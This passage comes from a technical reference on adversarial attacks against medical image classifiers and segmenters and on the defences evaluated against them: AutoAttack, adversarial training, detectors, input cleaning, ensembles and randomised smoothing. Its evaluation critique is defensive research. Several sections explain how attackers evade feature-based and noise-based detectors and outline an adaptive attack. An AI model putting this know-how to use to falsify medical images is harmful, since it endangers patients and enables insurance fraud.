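where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_r is the score of its strongest rival, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. The form in AutoAttack, which aims at particular wrong classes, also uses the fourth-highest score. Many medical classifiers have only two classes, so their testers need a substitute, such as the plain difference between the two scores.

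The third attack searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. This is stricter than reporting only the attack with the highest average success rate, because different attacks succeed on different images.

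Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 published models whose output involved no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under the first version of PGD and 0% under the second. Another clearly showed the second warning sign, because the black-box attack left it with 20% accuracy while the three white-box attacks left between 32% and 79%.

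A model isn't necessarily weak just because Square Attack does more damage to it than the white-box attacks. This also happened, by a small margin, with Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which kept 88.5% accuracy under all four AutoAttack attacks combined. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models.

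A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had already run attacks meant to be adaptive. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

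Some failures were simple mistakes. In one project, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the ordinary loss and over 32% with another, a much wider gap than usual. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out the step that takes the sign of each slope. They also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak model that resists it. AutoAttack had covered four of the 13 defences they examined, but it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks defeated completely. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

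Medical software may resize an image, compress it or reject it for poor quality before the classifier processes it. An adaptive test has to attack this whole sequence. Otherwise, it measures only the classifier, whose result may be better or worse than the full product's.

### Measures that disagree

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct cases that the attack turns wrong, whereas robust accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right under attack. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 cases. Model A gets 900 right, but the attack turns 270 of those wrong. Model B gets 700 right, and the attack turns 105 of those wrong. Some papers use "success rate" for the share of all inputs that are wrong after the attack, which is shown in the last row of the table.

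| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered cases | 90% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 15% |
| Robust accuracy | 63% | 59.5% |
| All errors after the attack | 37% | 40.5% |

Model B looks twice as good as model A by attack success rate, but A gives more patients the right answer under attack. The last row also favours A, so two papers could each report a "success rate" for these models and rank them in opposite orders.

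*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses another measure, the fooling ratio, which is the share of all images whose predicted label changes under attack. It measures consistency most directly because it includes images the model already misclassified. If the attacker does not alter those images, the ratio is 27% for A and 10.5% for B.

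None of these measures is enough on its own. A program that answers "no cancer" to everyone has an attack success rate and a fooling ratio of zero. If 5% of the people screened have cancer, the program's robust accuracy is 95%, far better than A's or B's, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A report should therefore include performance on unaltered cases for each class, as well as the effect of the attack.

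### A study of 3,500 combinations

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues examined what the success rate leaves out. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on tissue slides, skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays. They made adversarial examples on each model using seven attacks and five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, then tried them on every model of the same family. For each of the 3,500 resulting combinations, they recorded the success rate, the ℓ2 size of the change and two scores of how similar the original and altered images looked.

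Examples made on one transformer succeeded against another 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Between different convolutional networks, the success rate ranged from 72.0% to 82.4%. It had almost no correlation with the size of the change (0.03) or with the main similarity score (−0.11). Black-box success against convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew sixteenfold. The success rate alone therefore did not distinguish an almost invisible change from one that a radiologist would notice at once.

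That is a good reason to report the size of the change, but the flat curve is also a warning sign, and the study's design could explain it. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs, without further training on the medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a success, including those the model had misclassified before the attack. A model that guesses at random among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time with no attack. If most of the "successes" were errors of this kind, a larger budget could add few more, and the correlations would be close to zero for the same reason.

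The paper gives no accuracy for unaltered images, so readers can't tell how many errors the attacks caused, which also makes the transfer figures doubtful. One attack, which combined gradients from all the models in a family, reached 92.3% in the black-box setting, while the other six reached about 81%. But the combined models apparently included the target, in which case the attack was not black-box.

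### X-rays with several findings

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a changed label can mean many things. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) propose comparing the model's k most probable findings with the k most probable in the reference labels and reporting the share that match. They applied PGD with ε = 1/255 and 25 steps to six networks of the same design, each trained on a different dataset and able to report 18 findings.

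With k = 1, the network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the most robust, at 13.8%, while the one trained on the PadChest collection scored 8.3%. With k = 3, the PadChest network was the most robust, at 34.9% compared with 21.4% for the NIH network. However, the k = 3 measure has a weakness, because an X-ray with only one finding has no second or third, so those places must be filled arbitrarily.

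Ghamizi and colleagues also tried to measure how serious the errors were, using an attack that pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it first predicted. This lowered the NIH network's score for k = 1 from 13.8% to 2.7%. Another network was the most robust by mean squared error in the same test, although its top finding was never correct. Reporting how often the attack removes or adds each finding would be clearer for a clinic.

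The results include two of the warning signs. Average robust accuracy for k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as ε grew, which the researchers suspect happened because 25 steps were too few. For three of the six networks, examples made on any of the other five did more damage than examples made on the network itself. The study therefore doesn't support its claim that some chest X-ray models actually resist attack.

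### Outlines of organs and lesions

An attack can distort a segmentation model's outline slightly or completely, so researchers usually report the Dice score before and after the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) also reports intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. This second score adds little because, for a single image, each score determines the other. For example, a Dice score of 0.76 always means an intersection over union of 0.61.

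A model's outline can change after an attack even if its Dice score stays the same. Suppose a nodule covers 100 pixels, and the model's outline also covers 100 pixels, 76 of them inside the nodule. The outline's Dice score is 0.76, the average that *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) reports for unaltered images. After an attack, the model might draw a different 100-pixel outline that also has 76 pixels inside the nodule, and get the same score. But the two outlines might share only 52 pixels, so their Dice score with each other would be 0.52. A consistency test should compare the two outlines directly and set a clinically meaningful limit, such as a change in diameter that would alter treatment.

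Masked gradients are also harder to rule out in segmentation. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) explains that researchers have struggled to adapt gradient-free attacks to segmentation, because the model makes a separate decision for every pixel. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found one model slightly more robust than others under 20 steps of PGD, but concluded that it was "merely harder to attack". Two stronger attacks designed for segmentation would not run on that model without substantial changes to its code.

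### Explanations that change while the label does not

Some medical software produces a map highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced its answer. A clinician might use this map to decide where to take a biopsy, so the map is also an output, and it can change while the diagnosis stays the same.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains why this happens in common networks. Their score is made of flat pieces, and its slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet. Suppose a score equals the larger of two pixel values, 0.501 and 0.500. A map based on slopes gives all the credit to the first pixel. If the second pixel rises by 0.002, all the credit moves to it, although the score rises by only 0.001.

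In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues searched for changes of at most 2/255 that disturbed the map without changing the label. They tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on skin images, retinal scans and chest X-rays, attacking 100 images per method. The result again depended on the measure. For one network on skin images, maps made with Saliency, a basic method, before and after the attack scored 0.29 out of 1 for visual similarity, but 0.75 for whether the important regions stayed in roughly the same places.

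SmoothGrad, the method that held up best on convolutional networks, scored 0.62 for visual similarity under attack on the same network. It also scored 0.62 with reduced contrast, and 0.61 with either JPEG compression or speckle noise. Such similar scores from such different changes suggest another cause, which may be SmoothGrad's own randomness. It averages maps from randomly disturbed copies of the image, so two maps of an unaltered image may also differ. As with language models, the tester should first measure how much the output varies when the input stays the same.

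An attack that leaves a model's label unchanged may still change its explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps sharper but could make them less stable.

### What medical studies do in practice

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 to 2021. Each study used only one X-ray collection, and nine tested only one network design. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them with few steps and small budgets.

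Of the recent studies, the one by Mouton and colleagues comes closest to good practice because they ran AutoAttack and reported accuracy before and after the attack. At ε = 4/255, the balanced accuracy of their adversarially trained networks fell from 76.1% to 57.5% on tissue images and from 83.7% to 73.9% on chest X-rays, and the accuracy of models that relied on nonrobust features fell to zero. They tested only one perturbation budget, so the results don't show how quickly accuracy declines as the budget grows.

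*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* is stronger on the clinical side. A clinician read the altered images, and the researchers recommend that future studies compare specific regions and signs of disease before and after the attack. They also suggest using clinically constrained attacks alongside the usual pixel attacks. They acknowledge that they tested only a limited set of disease classifiers and network designs.

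## Whether defences restore consistent output

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, but it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Developers who want to avoid that loss can screen for altered images, clean every image before classification, or combine several networks. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, but only for small changes to an image.

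### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image within the budget. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. One training step goes as follows.

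1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD against the network as it currently is, often for seven steps, to find a damaging δ for each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Seven steps of PGD need seven extra rounds of backpropagation per batch, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

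A linear classifier shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy. In an earlier example, disease brightened half the pixels of a scan by 0.005 and darkened the rest by the same amount, and healthy scans had the reverse pattern. A classifier that uses this pattern is almost never wrong on unaltered scans. The pattern moves the score towards the right answer by at most 0.005 times the sum of the absolute weights, but an attacker with ε = 0.01 can move it the other way by 0.01 times that sum. Under attack, any weight on the pattern does more harm than good, so adversarial training drives the weights to zero. Attackers can then no longer use the pattern to fool the classifier, but the classifier also loses the accuracy the pattern gave it on unaltered scans.

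A method called TRADES lets the developer set the price of stability. *SORA* (2026) gives its objective, which in the notation used here is

min over θ of the average of { J(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL[ f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ] }.

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is β = 6. Suppose one network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% on an unaltered scan and 60% on the worst altered copy, while another gives it 70% on both. The first has a loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and the second has a loss of 0.36 and a divergence of zero. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.36, so training favours the more accurate network. With β = 6, they are 1.46 and 0.36, so it favours the more consistent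 one. The divergence term doesn't contain the correct label, so it rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong.

### What it costs in medical studies

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) benchmarks these methods. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 binary classifier for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong.

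| Training | Unaltered | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 58.8% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 25.4% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

MART is right on only 55.0% of unaltered photographs, and random guessing would be right on about half, so its apparent lead at the largest budget may not show that it is a better defence. A program that always gave the more common answer might do about as well at every budget. Of the collection's 1,200 photographs, 960 were used for training, which leaves 240 for testing and gives each figure a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

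On other tasks, adversarial training caused a smaller loss of performance on unaltered images. For skin images with two classes, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 64.9% to 61.2% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 1.6% to 34.8%. For chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, the AUC on unaltered images stayed about the same (0.710 before and 0.714 after), while the AUC under PGD at 1/255 rose from 0.233 to 0.671. At 8/255 it rose only to 0.355, still worse than guessing. For networks that outline the lungs, the Dice score fell only from 0.988 to 0.981 on unaltered X-rays and rose from 0.246 to 0.860 under an attack of 8/255.

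The three classification tasks had 960, 2,000 and 8,000 training images, and the loss in performance shrank as the number grew. In a study described earlier, adversarial training on a much larger X-ray collection caused no significant loss. More data may therefore reduce the loss, although the tasks also differ in other ways and the X-ray results use a different measure.

Using a larger network also helped. When the eye task had several grades of disease instead of two answers, adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 28.3% accurate under attack at 8/255, while the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 was 41.5% accurate. The larger network was also more accurate on unaltered images. This is further evidence against Ma and colleagues' explanation that medical models are vulnerable mainly because they are too large.

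The same benchmark covers vision-language models that match X-rays to written descriptions. The best of three robust training methods gave an AUC of 0.866 on unaltered images from the CheXpert collection and 0.694 under a 20-step PGD attack.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried to make models resist both attacks and changes of contrast. Their objective is

J(f(x + δ*), y) + λ · JSD[ f(x), f(a(x)), f(x + δ*) ],

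where δ* is the change that PGD finds, a(x) is a copy of the image with altered contrast or other ordinary changes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how far the three outputs differ from their average. The network therefore has to classify the attacked image correctly and give similar probabilities for all three versions.

On chest X-rays, none of the methods that trained on adversarial examples lost accuracy on unaltered images. Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the combined method under strong attacks, but remained sensitive to contrast. On lung ultrasound, the combined method was more than 70% accurate under the strongest attack tested, compared with about 30% for an earlier way of combining the two kinds of training. However, the combined method lost some accuracy on unaltered ultrasound images.

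The mammogram results are harder to interpret. The combined method did best at most budgets, but even the undefended network stayed above 50% until ε reached 5, and plain adversarial training rarely beat it by more than 5 points. The researchers suggest that images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels are harder to attack. Their attack may also have been too weak, since they used only PGD with 20 steps.

Adversarial training covers only image changes within the limit set for training. An image generator can make changes outside that limit, so *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* added the generator's images to the training set, with limited success.

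### Detecting altered images

A hospital could keep its accurate but fragile classifier and reject altered images before anyone acts on the result. Ma and colleagues found altered images surprisingly easy to detect. They attacked their eye, chest and skin classifiers with four methods, then trained a second, simple classifier to recognise altered images from the features (numbers computed from the image) in the attacked network's second-last layer. Its AUC was at least 0.986 in every test. A detector trained only on single-step attacks also recognised the other three kinds perfectly. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often have an AUC below 0.80.

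Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explained why. In a network with two possible diagnoses, the slope of the loss for feature i in the second-last layer is

(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁),

where p₁ is the probability of the diagnosis the attacker wants, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights that connect the feature to the two diagnoses. The first bracket shrinks as the attack succeeds but never changes sign, and the second is constant. Every step therefore pushes each feature the same way, and the features end up far outside the range of any real image.

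An attacker who knows this can prevent it. Yao and colleagues modelled the features of normal images in each layer as one or more bell-shaped clusters, then added a penalty to the attack that grows as the altered image's features move away from the nearest cluster. The table gives each detector's AUC against ordinary PGD and PGD with this penalty, at a budget of 1/256.

| Detector | What it looks for | Retina | Chest X-ray |
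|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Few training images of the same class nearby | 0.994 → 0.734 | 1.000 → 0.823 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from normal features, allowing for their spread | 1.000 → 0.042 | 1.000 → 0.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Unusual spacing of the nearest neighbours | 0.996 → 0.732 | 1.000 → 0.491 |
| Support vector machine | A boundary learned from normal and altered images | 0.998 → 0.231 | 1.000 → 0.058 |
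| Neural network | The same, learned by a network | 1.000 → 0.586 | 1.000 → 0.337 |

The hidden attacks still changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of retinal images and 90.9% of X-rays. When the attacker knew the network's design but not its parameters, attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/256 changed 68.2% of the retinal diagnoses and still evaded most of the detectors.

An AUC near zero means that the altered images looked more normal than the real ones. A defender who noticed this could reverse the rule and reject images that look too typical. That would help only until the attacker found out and could aim for an average level of normality instead. The group's follow-up, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), concludes that defences which look only for outlying features are deficient.

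### A detector that adds noise

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposed a detector that needs no training. It adds Gaussian noise to an image, usually with a standard deviation of 0.03, and compares the classifier's output before and after. The noise should hardly affect the output for a clean image, but should disrupt an attacker's carefully computed pattern and push the output back towards the original diagnosis. The detector flags an image if the output moves by more than twice the standard deviation seen with clean images.

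The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. They did not test an adaptive attack, but they conclude that nobody can craft one against the detector, reasoning that it is hard to make an attack that survives noise.

The researchers' attacks were unusually easy to undo because each one stopped as soon as the label changed. This left the altered image just across the boundary between the two diagnoses, where a small disturbance could restore the original label. The researchers also discarded failed attacks and images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack. For one network on chest X-rays, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images when all 624 cases were included, compared with an average of 99.1% in the main results.

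In the same data, the detector caught 98.0% of the attacks on images for which the classifier had originally given the correct answer a probability above 80%. The published counts imply that it caught only about 71% where that probability was between 50% and 70%, and a fraudster would choose these borderline images anyway.

It also isn't always hard to make an attack that survives noise. The linear classifier at the beginning of this reference gave one patient's scan a score of +0.30, and an attack of 0.01 per pixel lowered it to −0.20. Gaussian noise of 0.03 typically moves the score by 0.03 × 0.001 × 224, or about 0.007, whether or not the scan has been altered, so the detector would measure no difference between the altered scan and the original. Deep networks are not linear, so this doesn't prove that the detector fails on them, but it shows that the general argument is wrong.

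An adaptive attack would be simple to write. PGD would average its gradients over many noisy copies of the image and continue after the label flipped, until the label stayed wrong under noise. An extra loss term would penalise any difference between the outputs with and without noise. To support their claim, the researchers would need to run this attack with enough noisy copies, steps and restarts that adding more did not make it more successful. They would count every image that was misdiagnosed without raising an alarm. They would also have to show that the attack works with the detector off, since a broken attack would make any detector look good. If independent teams then tried to break the detector and failed, it would be reasonable to call it robust so far, but claiming that no attack can exist would require a proof.

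False alarms would be a problem even without adaptive attacks. Suppose someone has altered one image in 1,000. Among 100,000 images, the detector would flag about 95 of the 100 altered ones and about 3,000 of the rest, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning processes every image to try to remove any noise an attacker has added. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* describes several versions. One retunes JPEG compression for networks that outline organs. Another trains a network to remove noise, judging its success by both the pixels and the classifier's internal features. A third, MedRDF, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, cleans each copy with a trained denoiser and takes a majority vote on the diagnosis. None requires the hospital to retrain its classifier.

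Cleaning an image to remove an attack can also remove signs of disease. Suppose a program replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. If an attacker has moved every pixel up or down by 0.01 in an irregular pattern, averaging typically shrinks the change to about 0.003, a third of its size. But a bright speck one pixel wide, which can be an early sign of cancer on a mammogram, falls to a ninth of its original contrast.

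An attacker who knows about the averaging can use a smoother pattern, which passes through almost unchanged. Running PGD on the cleaning step and the classifier together finds such patterns automatically. If the cleaning step has no usable slope, the attacker can add Athalye and colleagues' workaround.

### Combining several networks

Networks trained on the same task tend to make the same mistakes under attack, so averaging their outputs may not help much. Wiedeman and Wang tried to make the networks in an ensemble depend on different evidence when classifying electrocardiograms. During training, "decorrelation" penalises a network if a linear formula can predict its features from those of another network. "Fourier partitioning" filters the recording so that each network receives a different range of frequencies. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to the roughly six hours needed to train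 each network, and partitioning added almost no time.

The table gives the accuracy of four ensembles on single-channel recordings with four classes and 12-channel recordings with nine classes. The researchers ran PGD against all the networks in an ensemble at once. The scale of ε differs between the two datasets.

| Ensemble | 1 channel, unaltered | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | 12 channels, unaltered | ε = 0.05 |
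|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82% | 66.82% | 2.81% | 80.28% | 13.46% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.58% | 58.97% | 5.63% | 80.28% | 8.76% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35% | 78.55% | 53.34% | 58.37% | 21.75% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.07% | 76.79% | 58.62% | 58.06% | 33.96% |

Combining ordinary networks into an ensemble helped against weak attacks but not against stronger ones. Han and colleagues' smooth attack had changed 74% of a single network's correct answers. At the same budget, it lowered the ordinary ensemble's accuracy from 83.82% to 68.93%, a loss of about 18% of its correct answers.

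Decorrelation and partitioning together did not restore the right answers either, but they helped identify unreliable ones. The researchers measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. Uncertainty is high if one network is certain of a normal rhythm and another of atrial fibrillation, but zero if both give each diagnosis 50%, because they agree. The researchers then count how often an ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds for "certain". At ε = 50, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble scored 67.72% on this measure, the adversarially trained one 57.19% and the ordinary one 17.49%.

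Since the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble got only 5.63% of those recordings right, nearly all of its score came from assigning high uncertainty to wrong answers. This would be useful where a clinician can review the uncertain cases. In a simulation where half the recordings were attacked and the least certain cases went to clinicians, the ensemble left the fewest errors on the 12-channel data. The researchers assumed the clinicians were always right. The best attack on this defence would push all the networks towards the same wrong diagnosis, which would lower their uncertainty as well as their accuracy.

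Adversarial training achieved much higher accuracy under attack, but on the 12-channel recordings it lowered accuracy on unaltered data by almost 22 points. Wiedeman and Wang attribute this to the size of the input, which requires larger networks and longer training.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, whose stability can be proved. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the best possible guarantee for the version that uses Gaussian noise. To label an image, g adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the result with f, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

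Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common label, A, to a noisy copy of the image, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up, B. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ, so pA and pB can't change much.

To find the largest possible change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose the most votes for A while still matching the observed pA. They proved that it is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to δ. In that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from the image, where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Moving the image by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves A with a probability of at least

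Φ[Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ].

By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to at most

Φ[Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ].

A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius, the ℓ2 distance within which g cannot change its answer:

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)].

The linear classifier provides a check on the formula. With σ = 0.25, noise gives the classifier's score a standard deviation of 0.056, so a score of +0.30 is 5.36 standard deviations from zero. The formula gives R = 0.25 × 5.36 = 1.34. Spread over 50,176 pixels, this is 0.006 per pixel, which equals the smallest change found to flip this patient's label.

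In a less clear-cut case, with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over the same number of pixels, that is 0.0026 per pixel, less than one grey level in 255.

The same distance is clinically large when it is concentrated in one place. The nodule in an earlier example covered 6 × 6 pixels and was 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, so painting over it was a change of 0.6. An attacker who made a change of 0.58 could reduce the nodule's extra brightness from 0.1 to about 0.003, again less than one grey level. If g reported the nodule in the original X-ray with R = 0.58, the theorem would guarantee that it also reported a nodule in a copy where nobody could see one. The guarantee would still not cover harmlessly brightening the whole image by 0.2, which is a change of 44.8.

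### What the guarantee costs

More noise allows the guarantee to cover a larger radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a guaranteed accuracy of 49% within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a guaranteed accuracy of 12% within a radius of 3.

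Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it by sampling. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, a tester who wants 99.9% confidence can say only that pA is above 0.99993. At σ = 0.25 that gives a radius of 0.95, so the tester cannot certify the linear classifier's true radius of 1.34.

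Because the noise is random, g could also give different answers when a hospital submits the same file twice, if two labels get almost the same number of votes. To avoid this, the program can return no answer when the vote is close.

### Certified results on medical images

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied smoothing to networks that outline organs and lesions. They added noise to each image, removed most of it with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs, and had the network label each pixel. They repeated this 100 times per image. The table shows certified Dice scores for chest X-rays. A certified Dice score is the overlap with the correct outline that the method guarantees for any change to the image within the radius. The first row gives the same network's ordinary Dice score without smoothing.

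| Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The lungs and heart, which are large, keep most of their scores, while the clavicles lose nearly all of theirs. Laousy and colleagues attribute this to the clavicles' small size and suggest that denoising removes fine detail. The scores also somewhat overstate performance, because they leave out pixels for which the program gave no answer. The X-rays were 512 × 512 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest radius, spread evenly across the image, changes each pixel by only a third of a grey level.

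For skin lesions, the certified score fell only from 0.85 at the smallest radius to 0.77 at the largest, but for colonoscopy images it had already fallen to 0.45 at a radius of 0.34. An earlier method without a denoiser scored slightly higher on chest X-rays at the smallest radius, but its score fell to almost zero at the largest.

Vision-language models need similar preparation to cope with the noise. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which keeps a medical model accurate on noisy images by adjusting the text prompt, and requires much less computation.

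Smoothing guarantees the label but not the confidence that comes with it. If a hospital sends only low-confidence cases to a radiologist, an attacker could keep a wrong label and raise its confidence so that nobody checks it. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to limit this. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. Their upper limit on that gap under attack is

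gap on clean images + allowance for sampling error + L·R,

where L is the steepest slope of the confidence score among the images in the bin and R is 0.1.

On eight medical datasets, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with 30% to 48% for the other methods tested, but a true guarantee should not fail so often. L is the slope at the original image, and the slope may be steeper a short distance away. L can also be close to zero when a network is very confident, the same problem that makes PGD fail on masked gradients. The allowance for sampling error doesn't limit how many labels an attack can change. On three further datasets whose test images differed from the training images, the limit held in only 23% to 57% of bins for a ResNet-18. "Certified" is too strong a word for this work, which Fillioux and colleagues call an exploratory first step.

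### Who bears the cost

If a defence makes a model less sensitive to disease, the model will probably miss it first in patients with small or faint signs. Noise and denoising hide small structures before large ones, as with the clavicles. Adversarial training penalises reliance on any difference that an attacker could erase within the perturbation budget, which may include the signs of an early cancer.

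Overall accuracy can hide this loss almost completely. Suppose that 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. If a defence lowers the share of cancers that the software finds from 90% to 80%, the software misses six more, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. The clinic could lower the threshold for recalling women until the software finds those six cancers again, but it would then call back more healthy women for unnecessary tests.

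A defence may benefit some people and harm others. In the fraud scenario, a robust classifier saves the insurer money, but an honest patient may be refused treatment because the classifier no longer recognises their melanoma. A hospital with no reason to expect attacks would accept worse results for its patients in exchange for protection it may never need.

The benchmark figures give a rough estimate of how common attacks would have to be for adversarial training to improve overall accuracy. In the two-answer eye task, it lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on unaltered images and raised it by 42.1 points under the strongest attack, so more than 23% of images would have to be under attack. The break-even point is 10% for skin images and 73% for the 12-channel electrocardiograms at ε = 0.05. No hospital should expect attack rates this high. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful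 and leaves out any benefit under ordinary variation, which can be large. For chest X-rays, adversarial training did not measurably lower accuracy on unaltered images, so this trade-off does not arise.

Most of these studies report accuracy or AUC, which do not show which patients would be worse off. A more useful comparison would set the defended and undefended models to detect the same share of disease, then count the extra false alarms, with separate results for small and early lesions.

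## Clinician review and regulation

A changed output harms a patient only if someone acts on it. A clinician who also looks at the image can disagree with the software, and regulators can require manufacturers to test for such failures before a product goes on sale. How much either safeguard helps depends on what changed the output.

### Radiologists looking for altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues altered mammograms to try to deceive both radiologists and software. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. One generator added cancerous-looking tissue to negative mammograms, and another removed it from positive ones. The images came from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy.

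A separate classifier, trained to detect cancer, correctly labelled 363 of the 438 unaltered test images. It gave the opposite label to the altered versions of 251 of those 363 (69.1%). Removing cancer changed its label for 42 of 44 images, and adding cancer changed it for 209 of 319.

As with the diffusion attack on chest X-rays, a changed label here isn't necessarily an inconsistency, because the generators were meant to change the visible disease. A patient whose tumour has been erased from the image is still in danger, but a more stable classifier would not help her, so the hospital needs to protect the image file.

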